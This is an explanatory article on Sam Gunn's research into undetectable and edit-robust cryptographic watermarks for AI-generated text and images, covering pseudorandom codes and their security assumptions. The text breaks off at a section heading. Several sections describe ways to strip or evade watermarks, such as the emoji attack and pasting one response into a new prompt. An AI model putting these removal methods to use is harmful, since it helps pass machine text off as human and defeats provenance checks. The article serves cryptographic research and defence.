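# Sam Gunn on undetectable and robust watermarks for AI-generated content

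## Gunn's background and the first undetectable text watermark, 2022–2023

A watermark for AI-generated content is a hidden signal that the operator of a generative model places in the model's text or images so that a detector can later recognise them. Teachers who suspect plagiarism and people trying to trace mass-produced propaganda want such a detector. The obvious alternative is to train a classifier to tell human writing from machine writing. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalled that early classifiers flagged the American Declaration of Independence as possibly machine-written. He expected the problem to get worse, because language models are designed to write what a person would write. A watermark avoids this problem because the operator deliberately adds a difference and keeps the key for finding it. However, a difference big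 enough to detect may also spoil the text or be noticeable to users.

Sam Gunn is a cryptographer who works on watermarks that nobody without the key can notice. Gunn was an undergraduate at the University of Texas at Austin and then a doctoral student at UC Berkeley, with a Google PhD Fellowship. Much of Gunn's other research is in quantum computing and cryptography, including a 2019 paper with Aaronson on how hard it is for an ordinary computer to fake a quantum computer's benchmark scores, and later papers on cryptographic commitments to quantum states. In late 2025, Aaronson, in *Theory and AI Alignment*, called Gunn "my former UT undergrad (now Berkeley PhD student)" and named Gunn among several theorists whose work on watermarking had gone well beyond Aaronson's own. Gunn wrote the first of these watermarking papers with Miranda Christ of Columbia University and Or Zamir, then at Princeton,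 and the three list themselves as equal contributors. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) defined what it means for a watermark to be undetectable and built one.

### How the first watermarks biased a model's choices

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and GPT-4's vocabulary has 100,277 of them. Given the prompt and the text so far, the neural network computes a number called a logit for every token. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities by giving token k, whose logit is l_k, the probability exp(l_k) divided by the sum of exp(l_i) over all tokens i. The operator's server draws one token at random with those probabilities, appends it and runs the network again, until it draws a token that marks the end of the response. Because the draw happens outside the network, an operator can change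 how the draw works without retraining the network.

The most direct way to use this freedom is to favour some tokens over others. In *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) seed a random number generator with a hash of the previous token and use it to split the vocabulary into green and red lists. In the strict version, the server never picks a red token. This badly damages the text when only one token fits. For example, the token after "Barack" is nearly always "Obama", which may be red. The softer version adds a constant δ to the logit of each green token before the softmax, which has a large effect when several tokens are plausible but very little when one is nearly certain.

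Anyone with the hash and the generator can detect the watermark by rebuilding the lists and counting the green tokens. If a fraction γ of the vocabulary is green, unwatermarked text of T tokens should contain about γT green ones, and the test statistic z = (green count − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)) measures the excess in standard deviations. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flagged text as watermarked when z > 4, which gives a false-positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, they detected 98.4% of 200-token passages from a 1.3-billion-parameter model. The passages they missed were mostly low-entropy, often ones where the model had reproduced memorised text.

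The drawback is that the watermark changes the model's probabilities. If a green word and a red word are equally likely, setting δ = 2 raises the green word's share of their combined probability from 50% to 88%. A user who can compare the watermarked model with the original can detect this change by repeating one prompt a few dozen times.

Aaronson had already found a way around this while on leave at OpenAI. He described it in November 2022 in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. His method leaves the probabilities unchanged and replaces the random draw with a pseudorandom one, using a standard cryptographic tool called a pseudorandom function. Anyone with the function's secret key can compute it quickly, but no efficient observer without the key can distinguish its outputs from those of a truly random function.

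For each candidate token i, the server feeds the function the last four tokens plus the candidate and gets a number r_i between 0 and 1. If the model gives candidate i probability p_i, the server picks the token with the largest value of r_i^(1/p_i). When the r values are uniformly random, this rule picks token i with probability exactly p_i. Maximising r_i^(1/p_i) is the same as minimising −ln(r_i)/p_i, which is an exponential random variable with rate p_i, and the smallest of these variables is the i-th with probability p_i. So a user who cannot tell the r values from random numbers sees each token with its proper probability. The key's holder can recompute the r values from the text alone, without the prompt, and add up ln(1/(1 − r)) over all the five-token strings. The sum is systematically higher for watermarked text because the rule favours tokens whose r is close to 1.

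Aaronson told AXRP that the number of tokens needed to detect the watermark confidently grows as the inverse square of the average entropy per token (roughly, how unpredictable the model's choices are). A few hundred tokens seemed to be enough for OpenAI's working prototype. OpenAI never deployed it, partly because it feared losing customers to a competitor, but Aaronson said Google's SynthID uses something extremely similar.

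The scheme still leaves a trace because the r values depend only on a five-token window, so the same window always gives the same values. If a user asks the model twice to continue the same phrase, the watermarked version makes the same choice both times, even where the original would choose at random between two continuations. Christ and colleagues understood Aaronson's guarantee to hold only if no two outputs share a substring of a certain length. A user who writes the prompts can easily produce outputs that do.

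### What the 2023 definitions require

Christ and colleagues define a watermarking scheme as three algorithms. The first generates a secret key, the second answers prompts with watermarked text, and the third takes a text and the key and returns true or false. A security parameter λ sets how strong the guarantees are. A probability counts as negligible if it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in λ.

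*Undetectability* concerns an observer, D, who runs in polynomial time and may send any prompts to two systems, choosing each prompt in the light of earlier answers. The first system is always the original model. The second is either the original again or the watermarked version. The scheme is undetectable if, for every such D,

|Pr[D outputs 1 given Model and Model] − Pr[D outputs 1 given Model and Watermarked]| is negligible.

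The requirement is demanding because D has the original for comparison. It also guarantees that watermarked answers are no worse by any measure that a computer can evaluate efficiently without the key, since D could otherwise use that measure to tell the two cases apart.

In 2023, Kuditipudi and coauthors aimed for a weaker standard, which they called *distortion-free*. A watermark meets it if any single response has the same distribution as it would without the watermark, though several responses together may still show a pattern. Aaronson's scheme preserves the distribution of a single token, but it meets this standard for a whole response only if no run of four tokens repeats, because a repeated run produces the same r values.

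*Soundness* protects people who write their own essays from being falsely flagged. For every fixed text, the probability over the choice of key that the detector returns true must be negligible. This includes repetitive texts and texts by non-native speakers, whose writing classifiers flag more often. The guarantee assumes that the writer produced the text independently of the key.

*Completeness* means that the detector almost never misses the model's output, provided that generating it involved enough randomness. Mantri and Wang (2026) explain the need for this condition in *Watermarking for Generative Models*, a set of MIT lecture notes, using this kind of case: if someone asks for the first hundred prime numbers, the model and a careful person will write the same list, so a detector can't flag the model's list without also flagging the person's. Formally, a scheme is b(L)-complete if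 there is only a negligible chance that it produces an output of length L with at least b(L) bits of entropy and the detector misses it.

### Why the entropy of the actual output matters

Shannon entropy measures randomness averaged over everything a model might write. Christ and colleagues show by counterexample that high Shannon entropy does not guarantee that a model's output can carry a detectable watermark. Their example is a model that ends its response immediately with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise writes a uniformly random string of b/ε bits. Its average entropy is at least b, but when ε is small, nearly every response is empty. Soundness means the detector must not flag the empty response, and undetectability means the watermarked model must give it as often as the original does. So at most a fraction ε of the outputs, plus or minus a negligible amount, can carry a detectable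 watermark, however high the average entropy.

Their replacement is *empirical entropy*, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability of the output the model produced. It measures how many random bits went into that text, and its average over all outputs is the Shannon entropy. A slide deck by Christ, Gunn and Zamir, also titled *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, illustrates it with thirteen tokens. The model gave the first six probability 1, so they contribute nothing. The other seven had probabilities between 0.1 and 0.8 and together contribute about 10 bits, a third of them from the one token with probability 0.1.

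The new construction depends on a running total of empirical entropy, which the operator can compute during generation because the server has access to every probability it samples from. Most earlier work in steganography, the hiding of messages in innocent-looking text, assumed an encoder that could only sample from its source and so could not measure the randomness in the text so far.

### The construction

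It is simplest to treat the text as a string of bits. Each GPT-4 token fits in about 17 bits, and the model's token probabilities determine a probability for each successive bit, so any watermarking scheme for bits also works for tokens.

A simplified version of the scheme can answer only one prompt. The key is a list of uniformly random numbers u₁, u₂, … between 0 and 1. If the model gives the j-th bit probability p_j of being 1, the server outputs 1 when u_j ≤ p_j and 0 otherwise. Each u_j falls at or below p_j with probability exactly p_j, so the distribution of the response does not change. But the list has to be as long as the text, and a second response generated with the same list would be correlated with the first.

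A pseudorandom function F with a short key sk fixes the length problem, since the server can compute the numbers when it needs them. The correlation is harder to get rid of. Each response needs its own label r to feed into F, and the detector has to recover that label from the text, without a database and without a visible tag. The solution of Christ and colleagues is to let the beginning of the response serve as the label:

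1. The server draws bits from the model in the ordinary way, with real randomness, and keeps a running total of their empirical entropy.
2. When the total reaches λ bits, the server fixes everything written so far as the seed r.
3. For each later position j, it computes u_j = F_sk(r, j), reads the result as a number between 0 and 1, and outputs 1 if u_j is at most the model's probability of 1, and 0 otherwise.

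A response that ends before the total reaches λ carries no watermark, which keeps the scheme undetectable on prompts with only one sensible answer.

The proof of undetectability bounds the chance that two responses start with the same seed. As long as seeds are new, F's outputs look like fresh random numbers, and the response is what the original model would have produced. A seed with λ bits of empirical entropy has probability at most 2^−λ, so after t − 1 responses the next one repeats an old seed with probability at most (t − 1)·2^−λ. The slides show a sample text whose 40-bit seed takes up roughly its opening lines. For λ = 40, the bound summed over all responses reaches one half at about a million responses, so an operator worried about a determined observer would want a larger λ.

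The only unproved assumption is that pseudorandom functions exist. Cryptographers can build one from any one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert, and nearly all of cryptography already assumes that one-way functions exist.

### The detector and how much text it needs

The detector has the text and the key, and neither the prompt nor the model's probabilities. For each bit it recomputes u_j and assigns a score: ln(1/u_j) if the bit is 1, and ln(1/(1 − u_j)) if it is 0. In ordinary text the bits have nothing to do with the u values, and each score is an exponential random variable with mean 1. In watermarked text a 1 appears only when u_j is small enough, which pushes ln(1/u_j) up, and the same holds for a 0 with 1 − u_j. Integrating over u_j gives an expected score of

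1 + ln 2 · H(p_j),

where H(p_j) is the entropy of that bit. A fair coin toss scores 1.69 on average and a forced bit scores 1, the same as ordinary text.

Since the detector does not know where the seed ended, it tries every prefix of the text as a possible seed. For a prefix of i bits in a text of L bits, it adds up the scores of the remaining L − i bits and returns true if the total exceeds

(L − i) + λ√(L − i).

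Over n bits with an average of h bits of entropy each, the watermark adds ln 2 · h · n to the expected score. If λ = 40, and ignoring the length of the seed and random fluctuation in the score, this must exceed 40√n, so n must be larger than (40/(h ln 2))². For fully random bits (h = 1), that is about 3,330 bits, or some 200 tokens, but no readable text is that random. At h = 0.2, which is 3.4 bits of entropy per token, detection requires about 83,000 bits, or 4,900 tokens. Cutting the entropy to a fifth multiplies the required length by 25, the same inverse-square law that Aaronson found.

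That is far more text than the few hundred tokens Aaronson's prototype needed, mostly because the detection threshold is higher. The total score of n bits of unwatermarked text has a standard deviation of √n, so with λ = 40 the threshold is 40 standard deviations above the mean, while Kirchenbauer and colleagues used 4. The proofs use the same parameter for the seed and the threshold, but an implementer could set them separately. With a threshold of ten standard deviations, text with h = 0.2 would need only about 5,200 bits, or 300 tokens, and the false alarm rate would be roughly 2 in 100,000. The operator would lose the guarantee that false alarms essentially never happen. The 2023 paper is purely theoretical and reports no detection experiments, so it does not show how well a lower threshold would work on real essays.

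The theorem accounts for fluctuation and requires more entropy than the arithmetic does. Christ and colleagues prove the scheme complete for outputs with at least (4/ln 2)·λ√L bits of empirical entropy, or O(λ√L). For fully random text and λ = 40, this takes about 53,000 bits. Because the requirement grows with √L, a long text needs less entropy per bit than a short one. If the total entropy stays fixed, though, adding predictable text makes the watermark harder to detect.

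The scheme described so far fails if someone deletes the first sentence, because that also deletes the seed. In a second version, each block of watermarked text becomes the seed for the next block once it has accumulated enough entropy. The detector can then work from any unbroken passage with O(λ√L) bits of empirical entropy, but it has to try many more combinations of start and end points. Small edits scattered throughout the text still defeat this version, because changing a single bit of a seed makes every number derived from it useless.

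### Two limits on any undetectable watermark

The definition of undetectability restricts the observer to polynomial time, and Christ and colleagues prove that some such restriction is unavoidable. Suppose the key has K bits. An observer with unlimited computing power collects a moderate number of responses from the original model and from the suspect one, then runs the detector on all of them with each of the 2^K possible keys. If the suspect model is watermarked, the true key will probably stand out, flagging a fair share of the suspect's responses and almost none of the original's. If it is not, no key is likely to do so. The number of responses required is only polynomial in K; it is the search through the keys that takes exponential time. (A key long enough to supply fresh random numbers for every response would escape the argument, but only for an observer limited to a fixed number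 of queries.)

The other limit concerns predictable text and does not depend on the key. An output with empirical entropy of at most t bits has probability at least 2^−t, so there can be no more than 2^t such outputs. With a number of queries exponential in t, an observer can estimate how often each one appears in the original model and in the suspect one. A sound scheme that watermarks a noticeable fraction of these outputs has to shift their frequencies, which the observer can detect by comparing the two sets of estimates. The attack is easy for t = 10, where there are at most 1,024 such outputs, but infeasible for t = 100. No undetectable scheme can therefore watermark short factual answers or boilerplate code.

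This second result puts the minimum at roughly λ bits of entropy, regardless of the text's length, while the main construction needs λ√L. The same paper contains a much simpler scheme that comes close to the minimum. The server generates whole responses and, if their empirical entropy exceeds 6λ, keeps generating until the pseudorandom function maps one of them to a string of b zeros. That takes 1 + 2^b runs of the model on average and gives false positives at a rate of 2^−b. With b = 10, the server generates about a thousand responses to deliver one, and the scheme wrongly flags about one human text in a thousand. In 2023, Christ, Gunn and Zamir left open whether an efficient scheme with negligible false positives could also avoid the factor of √L.

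## Pseudorandom codes and watermarks that survive edits, 2024–2026

Scattered edits defeat the 2023 watermark, and making them takes no technical skill. In the "emoji attack", the user asks the model to put an emoji after every word and then deletes the emojis. The model chose each remaining word using a context that included the emojis, so the detector cannot recompute the pseudorandom numbers used to choose it. Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, point out that schemes of this kind can handle emojis at regular intervals, for example by hashing only every second token. They knew of no way to protect such a scheme when the model inserts the emojis at random.

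To survive scattered edits, the distortion-free watermark of Kuditipudi and coauthors essentially reuses a single secret random string for every response. The detector can line the text up with the string even after insertions and deletions. But reusing the string biases every response towards the same first word, the same second word and so on. An operator can rotate among many strings, but the detector then has to try each of them, and a patient user will still notice repeats. Christ and Gunn wanted a fresh string for every response, with all the strings sharing a structure that only the key holder can test for. They called the source of such strings a pseudorandom code, or PRC.

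### From seed to text

Suppose again that text is a string of bits. The server first draws a seed with one bit for each bit of text. Let p be the model's probability that the next bit is 1. If p is at most 1/2, the server outputs 1 with probability 2p when the seed bit is 1, and always outputs 0 when the seed bit is 0. If p is above 1/2, it always outputs 1 when the seed bit is 1, and outputs 1 with probability 2p − 1 when the seed bit is 0. With p = 0.3, for example, a seed bit of 1 raises the chance of a 1 to 0.6, and a seed bit of 0 lowers it to 0. A random seed bit is 1 half the time, so the overall chance of a 1 is still 0.3.

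In this example, the text bit matches the seed bit 80% of the time. The bits always match when the model gives 0 and 1 equal probability, and match no more often than chance when the model allows only one value. The response is therefore a noisy copy of the seed, so the detector can estimate the seed from the text without the prompt or the model. Edits add more noise: if 20% of the bits already differ from the seed and an editor flips 10% at random, 26% will differ.

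With a truly random seed, this procedure reproduces the original model exactly. Christ and Gunn replace the seed with a codeword from a pseudorandom code. The watermark is undetectable if codewords look random, and it survives edits if whoever holds the key can recognise a corrupted codeword.

Error correction and pseudorandomness are conflicting requirements. Error correction relies on redundancy, and the simplest code repeats every bit several times, which anyone can see. Pseudorandomness means that no efficient observer can find any pattern, even across many codewords. A watermark only has to show that content is watermarked, so a *zero-bit* pseudorandom code (PRC), whose decoder only detects whether a codeword is present, is enough.

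### Hidden parity checks

The starting point is Learning Parity with Noise (LPN), a standard cryptographic assumption. Let G be a random n × g matrix of bits, s a random vector of g bits, and e a noise vector of n bits, each of which is 1 with some small probability. Under LPN, no efficient algorithm can tell Gs + e (mod 2) from a random string, even if it has G. These strings can therefore serve as pseudorandom codewords, but the key holder needs information beyond G to detect them.

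Christ and Gunn use sparse parity checks. A parity check is a set of positions in a string, and the string satisfies it if those positions contain an even number of 1s. The operator draws r secret checks of t positions each, writes them as the rows of a matrix P, and draws a matrix G at random subject to PG = 0, so every noiseless codeword Gs satisfies every check. The operator can publish G for encoding and keep P for detection.

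To encode, the server outputs Gs + e + z, where z is a random string fixed when the keys are made. To detect, it adds z again to cancel it, then flags the string if fewer than (1/2 − r^(−1/4))·r checks fail. Without z, a string of all zeros would satisfy every check under every key, which would violate soundness. As a one-time pad, z also hides the codeword from whoever corrupts it, so the errors cannot depend on P.

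A check on a corrupted codeword still comes out even if an even number of its t positions are wrong. When each bit is wrong independently with probability p, this happens with probability

1/2 + (1 − 2p)^t / 2.

If t = 3 and there are 1,000 checks, treated as independent, a random string satisfies about 500 of them, with a standard deviation of about 16. A codeword with 10% errors satisfies about 756, clearly more than chance would produce, but one with 30% errors satisfies about 532, only two standard deviations above chance. The formal rule flags strings that satisfy more than 678 checks, so it catches the codeword with 10% errors but misses the one with 30%. Catching the latter under that rule would take about 950,000 checks.

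### Why the checks must grow with the text

Checks on fewer positions tolerate errors better, but an attacker can find them by trying every possible check. A string of 10,000 bits has about 167 billion possible checks on three positions, and the attacker can test each one by seeing whether the model's outputs satisfy it more than half the time. With 14 positions, there are about 10^45 possible checks, but a codeword with 10% errors satisfies only 522 of every 1,000 checks the code uses.

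If t is constant, the search takes polynomial time and the code is not pseudorandom. If t grows faster than log n, the excess over one half shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n, and no practical number of checks can detect it. Christ and Gunn therefore let t grow in proportion to log n. The excess is then a fixed power of 1/n, which polynomially many checks can detect, while the search takes roughly n^(log n) steps. This running time is called quasipolynomial, which means more than polynomial but far less than exponential.

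Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, found a mistake in the formula for the exact upper limit on t. For 1,000 checks and 10% errors, the original formula allows t = 8, but the decoding condition it was derived from fails above t = 4. The limit still grows as log n.

### What the security rests on

LPN concerns a uniformly random G, and this G was built around hidden checks. Christ and Gunn offer two ways to close the gap, so their code is pseudorandom if either of these assumptions holds:

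- LPN is hard even for an attacker with time 2^O(√n), where n is the length of the secret.
- LPN and a second problem, planted XOR, are both hard for polynomial-time attackers.

The first route makes G very narrow, with about log² n columns. They prove that such a G is statistically almost identical to a random matrix, so it does not usefully reveal the hidden checks. But s is then only about log² n bits long. Time polynomial in the length of the codeword is exponential in the square root of the length of s, so LPN has to withstand attacks that run that long.

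The second route allows a wider G and assumes that its checks are hard to notice. Under the planted XOR assumption, no efficient algorithm can distinguish a random linear space from one whose members all satisfy a single hidden sparse check. Christ and Gunn show that this assumption implies the version with many checks.

The first version of their paper assumed this for a number of samples proportional to n. An anonymous CRYPTO 2024 reviewer pointed to a published theorem that makes the assumption false for that many samples. Christ and Gunn had chosen the number for convenient notation, and they lowered it to n^(1−c) for a constant c > 0, which avoids the attack and keeps their results. The proof based on LPN alone never depended on this assumption.

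Ghentiyala and Guruswami (2025), in *New constructions of pseudorandom codes*, still regard planted XOR as the weakest point of the construction, because it is much newer than LPN. They show that a seemingly weaker assumption, in which the hidden check holds only approximately, is enough if LPN stays hard with less noise.

### Deletions and the majority code

Parity checks refer to fixed positions, so deleting one early bit shifts every bit after it and ruins the count. Standard codes for deletions add markers or other visible structure. Christ and Gunn instead adapted the repetition code, which writes each bit T times and decodes each block by majority vote.

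The *majority code* replaces each bit of a PRC codeword with a random block of T bits whose majority equals that bit. A block of T identical bits would be obvious, but a random block usually has an excess of around √T zeros or ones. Since the codeword's bits look random, so do the blocks.

The decoder divides the text it receives into the original number of equal blocks and takes the majority bit of each. Random deletions fall fairly evenly, so most bits in each new block come from the corresponding original block, and the majority is correct noticeably more than half the time. This turns deletions into ordinary bit errors, which the parity checks can handle. The method needs a lot of text because the proof requires the block length T to be much larger than the number of blocks. A 1,000-bit codeword would take well over a million bits.

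The resulting theorems cover any constant rate of random substitutions below one half and, with the majority code, any constant rate of random deletions below one. The watermark also survives cropping if the remaining text has enough entropy. But the substitutions and deletions must be random, so the theorems do not cover a person who chooses which words to delete. The deletion theorem also requires varied text with few repeated words, because it models mismatches between the seed and the text as independent random errors at a fixed rate. Wang and Shang (2025), in *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata*, call that assumption "clearly unrealistic".

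Low entropy makes the watermark hard to detect even in unedited text. Wang, Wang and colleagues implemented the substitution scheme on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, with t = 3 and responses of 1,024 tokens. They varied the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more likely as it rises. The detector could not find the watermark at temperatures of 1.0 and 1.2. At 1.4 it found the watermark in 60% of responses, but the text had begun to mix languages, and at 1.6 the text was nearly unreadable. Most bits of ordinary text are highly predictable, so the text agrees with its seed only slightly more often than chance. The scheme does not work for text of this length, though a longer response would give the detector more checks to count.

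### Public attribution

Christ and Gunn also describe a watermark that lets anyone confirm where a text came from. Robustness is a drawback here because someone could change a few words of a harmless response to make it offensive, then blame the model. So the server embeds a digital signature of the response so far, using a pseudorandom code that carries longer messages. A public algorithm extracts the signature and reports which portion the model produced word for word. No computationally efficient user can forge a signature for text the model never produced. The operator keeps a separate secret detector that tolerates edits.

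Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026) later combined the two properties for substitution edits in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*. In their scheme, a text passes only if it is close to something the model wrote, and the verifier can recover the original passage to see what changed.

### Edits that depend on earlier outputs

The second error in the 2024 paper concerned long responses, which contain several codewords in a row. The proof required errors that were independent of the key, but the model's output in one block can depend on the codewords in previous blocks. The revised version restores the independence by applying a one-time pad to each codeword before embedding it.

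Attackers can cause the same difficulty deliberately, since they can collect many responses before deciding what to change. In *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes*, Alrabiah, Ananth, Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024) repeat an example in which a model normally adds a robust watermark but omits it whenever the prompt already contains one. An attacker with a single response can't exploit this, but one with two queries can paste the first response into the second prompt and get unwatermarked text without editing anything.

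They proved that a slight modification of the 2024 code has no such weakness against substitutions, as other researchers had conjectured. Even an attacker who holds G cannot stop the detector from recognising a codeword if the fraction of bits changed stays below one half by some fixed margin. The proof relies on the number of sparse checks compatible with G being larger than any polynomial. To the attacker, P is a random sample of these checks. If the attacker changes few enough bits, clearly more than half of all the compatible checks remain satisfied, and with overwhelming probability so do clearly more than half of those in P. An attacker who knows P, however, can target the actual checks and evade detection by changing only a vanishing fraction of the bits.

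If the code has to carry a 0 or a 1, the limit falls to a quarter of the bits, and no PRC can do better. An attacker can take one codeword for 0 and one for 1, which agree in about half their positions, and build a string that keeps those positions and takes half of the rest from each codeword. The string differs from each codeword in about a quarter of its bits, and it can't decode to both 0 and 1.

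Attackers may also be able to query the detector, for example if a company offers one online. For this case, Alrabiah and colleagues define an *ideal* PRC by comparing it with an imaginary service. To encode a message, the service returns a fresh random string and stores it with the message. To decode a string, it looks for a stored string within distance δ and returns the corresponding message, or a failure symbol if it finds none. A PRC is ideal if no efficient user can distinguish it from this service. This single definition covers soundness, pseudorandomness and robustness.

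A decoder can fail this test by being too tolerant, because accepting strings beyond the limit may leak information about the key. To prevent this, they put a random seed inside the message and derive all the encoder's other random choices from it. The decoder recovers the seed, rebuilds the original codeword and measures its exact distance from the received string. Under the stronger form of LPN, this gives ideal PRCs for any δ below 1/4.

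When the encoding key is public, the corresponding standard is security against chosen-ciphertext attacks (CCA). Alrabiah and colleagues achieved it for a smaller constant δ, but only in the random oracle model, which treats a hash function as a perfectly random one. *Chosen Ciphertext Secure Pseudorandom Codes in the Standard Model* (Döttling, Joux and colleagues, 2026) achieves CCA security without a random oracle. *Advancing Pseudorandom Codes* (Chen, Mao and Yi, 2026) also avoids the random oracle, but achieves a weaker form of CCA security in which the attacker's queries end before the challenge.

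*Ideal Pseudorandom Code, Revisited* (Cao, 2026) examined a stricter setting, where the code is part of a larger system and an attacker can obtain a participant's secrets partway through. Parity-check codes cannot meet the security requirements of that setting.

### Why generic cryptography is not enough

The 2023 watermark needed only one-way functions, and PRCs are also easy to build from them if the error rate tends to zero as the text grows. The encoder writes many pairs, each consisting of a random string and its image under a secret pseudorandom function, and the decoder looks for one undamaged pair. If both strings have 40 bits, a pair survives a 1% error rate about 45% of the time, but a 30% error rate only about 4 times in ten trillion. Shorter strings would survive more often, but they would start to repeat, and a user would notice.

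Garg, Gunn and Wang (2025), in *Black-Box Crypto is Useless for Pseudorandom Codes*, prove that no "black-box" construction can avoid this conflict at a constant error rate. A black-box construction uses a cryptographic tool only through its inputs and outputs. One-way functions, public-key encryption and even idealised program obfuscation are therefore not enough when used this way.

The proof takes an arbitrary PRC that uses a random oracle and removes the oracle. Only polynomially many of the decoder's queries are frequent, so the answers to those can go into the secret key. Each of the others is rare, and random noise scatters the received string so widely that the encoder and decoder almost never make the same rare query. The decoder can therefore generate its own answers to the rare queries. This leaves a PRC with no oracle that is secure against unlimited computing power, which is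 impossible.

The theorem does not rule out constructions from specific problems such as LPN, which have algebraic structure. Döttling, Müller and Rajasree (2025) proved a similar separation at the same time in *Separating Pseudorandom Codes from Local Oracles*. They also showed that one-way functions are enough to build the code when it uses a large alphabet instead of bits.

### Newer codes and attacks on the old ones

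Ghentiyala and Guruswami built a public-key PRC from a different assumption, that a small planted pattern in a random hypergraph is hard to detect, though its security guarantee is only that an attacker's advantage tends to zero. They also built a PRC that needs no hardness assumption if the attacker has less than roughly n^1.5 bits of memory. Most generative models use more memory than that, so this second code is of little use for watermarking.

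Noah Golowich and Ankur Moitra's 2024 code handles insertions, deletions and substitutions chosen by an adversary, but it needs an alphabet that grows with the security parameter, and therefore far more entropy per word than real text has. In *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025), Christ, Golowich, Gunn, Moitra and colleagues get the same kind of protection with a binary alphabet. Their code tolerates some constant rate of worst-case edits, even from an attacker who has the detection key and unlimited computing power. It also avoids the quasipolynomial attacks that apply to all the earlier codes.

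The construction starts from Reed–Solomon codes, a classical family with fast decoders. The secret key shuffles the positions and separately relabels the symbols at each position, and every codeword then receives fresh noise. This leaves no small pattern for an attacker to search for. The detector undoes the shuffle and the relabelling, then runs the ordinary decoder.

Security rests on a new "permuted codes" conjecture that the results look random. Christ and colleagues show that it follows from an earlier conjecture, and that a number of codewords proportional to log n is statistically random. They also show that the general conjecture is false without the shuffle, the relabelling or the noise. This is reasonable early evidence, but few people have yet tried to break the conjecture. The guarantee for text is also weak in practice. If each token has entropy α, the watermark tolerates a share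 of edits on the order of α^7, so halving the entropy divides that share by about 128.

This construction has no public encoding key. Dyseryn, Francati and Venturi provide one for a binary code in *Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes from Distorted McEliece Assumptions* (2026). Their code tolerates substitutions in almost 1/6 of its bits and plausibly resists attacks whose running time grows much faster than those the 2024 code resists. They hide an efficiently decodable code by scrambling its generator matrix, an old idea due to McEliece. They could distinguish their first candidate's scrambled matrix from a random one in polynomial time, so they added a further distortion to prevent this. Döttling and colleagues use noise for the same purpose, and both approaches rely on new assumptions.

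Wang and colleagues worked out how much computation it takes to attack the original parity-check code at realistic sizes, in a paper accepted at USENIX Security 2026. Two of their attacks detect the watermark and a third removes it. For every setting they examined, the most efficient attack takes less computation than the claimed security level implies. One of the attacks exploits a flaw in how existing implementations generate keys, and the paper shows how to fix it.

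All three attacks assume that the attacker has the public encoding key G. An operator who only wants a watermark can keep G secret, although an attacker can still search for small checks using only the model's outputs. If G is public, they calculate that codewords would have to be longer than 2^24 bits for removal to take an attacker 2^128 steps, the usual security standard. The longest response they considered, 32,768 tokens, has room for about 2^20 bits.

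## An undetectable watermark for images, 2024–2026

Image generators leave more room for a codeword than language models because they start from thousands of random numbers, whatever the prompt. In *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* (2024), Gunn, Zhao and Song, all at UC Berkeley, hid a PRC codeword in those numbers. They tested the scheme on Stable Diffusion 2.1, an image model whose weights anyone can download.

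### From noise to image and back

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, which means it generates a compact array of numbers, called a latent, that a separate decoder network turns into pixels. For a 512 × 512 pixel image, the latent has 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers. Each number starts as an independent draw from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A neural network guided by the prompt then removes some of the noise at each of 50 steps. The sampler adds no further randomness, so the prompt and the starting noise determine the picture.

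Inversion estimates the starting noise by running the process backwards. An encoder converts the picture into a latent, and the detector then reverses the denoising steps. The detector doesn't know the prompt, so its estimate contains errors even if nobody has edited the picture. In *An early look at cryptographic watermarks for AI-generated content* (2025), the internet company Cloudflare tested a simple inversion method on 1,000 prompts and found that an average of 82% of the recovered numbers had the right sign. Gunn and colleagues used a slower, more accurate method, which also adjusts the latent until the decoder closely reproduces the picture.

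### A codeword in the signs

To make a watermarked image, the server does the following:

1. It draws a PRC codeword with 16,384 entries, each +1 or −1.
2. It draws 16,384 numbers from the normal distribution and keeps only their magnitudes.
3. It gives each magnitude the sign in the codeword and runs the model on the result as usual.

The sign of a normal random number is a fair coin toss, independent of its magnitude. With truly random signs, this procedure would be identical to the original model, so, as with text, the watermark is provably undetectable if the code is pseudorandom.

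The detector inverts the picture and tests the signs of the recovered values against the secret parity checks. It gives more weight to values far from zero, since an error is less likely to have changed their sign. At the default settings, a recovered value of 2 means the original was positive with probability 85%, while for a value of 0.1 the probability is 52%. The detector uses these probabilities to calculate how likely each check is to hold, then adds up the logarithms and compares the total with a threshold.

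The operator chooses a maximum false-positive rate F when making the key. Gunn and colleagues prove that any image produced independently of the key is flagged with probability at most F over the choice of key. For a fixed image, the random one-time pad in the key makes each check equally likely to count for or against a watermark, independently of the other checks. A standard inequality then bounds the probability of a high total. The detector's weights are based on an assumed pattern of inversion errors, but the bound holds even if that assumption is wrong.

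The codeword can also carry a message, such as a user ID, a timestamp or a digital signature. The decoder recovered 512 bits with nearly the same robustness as the detector, and about 2,500 bits from unaltered images.

### Watermarks that repeat a pattern

Two earlier watermarks also changed the starting noise, but they put the same pattern in every image. Tree-Ring (2023) takes the Fourier transform of the starting noise and sets the values in concentric rings to zero. The detector estimates the starting noise from the image and looks for unusually small values in those rings. The altered noise is no longer normally distributed, and a neural network can easily learn the pattern.

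Gaussian Shading (2024) fixes the signs of the latent vector's entries once, as the key, and draws new magnitudes for each image. A single image has the right distribution if the key is random, so the scheme is distortion-free. But all images from one key start in the same small region of the latent space. For a prompt about a rose breaking through a cube of ice, Gaussian Shading put the flower in the same place every time. The paper reported no loss of quality, but according to Gunn and colleagues, its code appears to have drawn a new key for every image, which would hide the repetition.

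### Tests of quality and detectability

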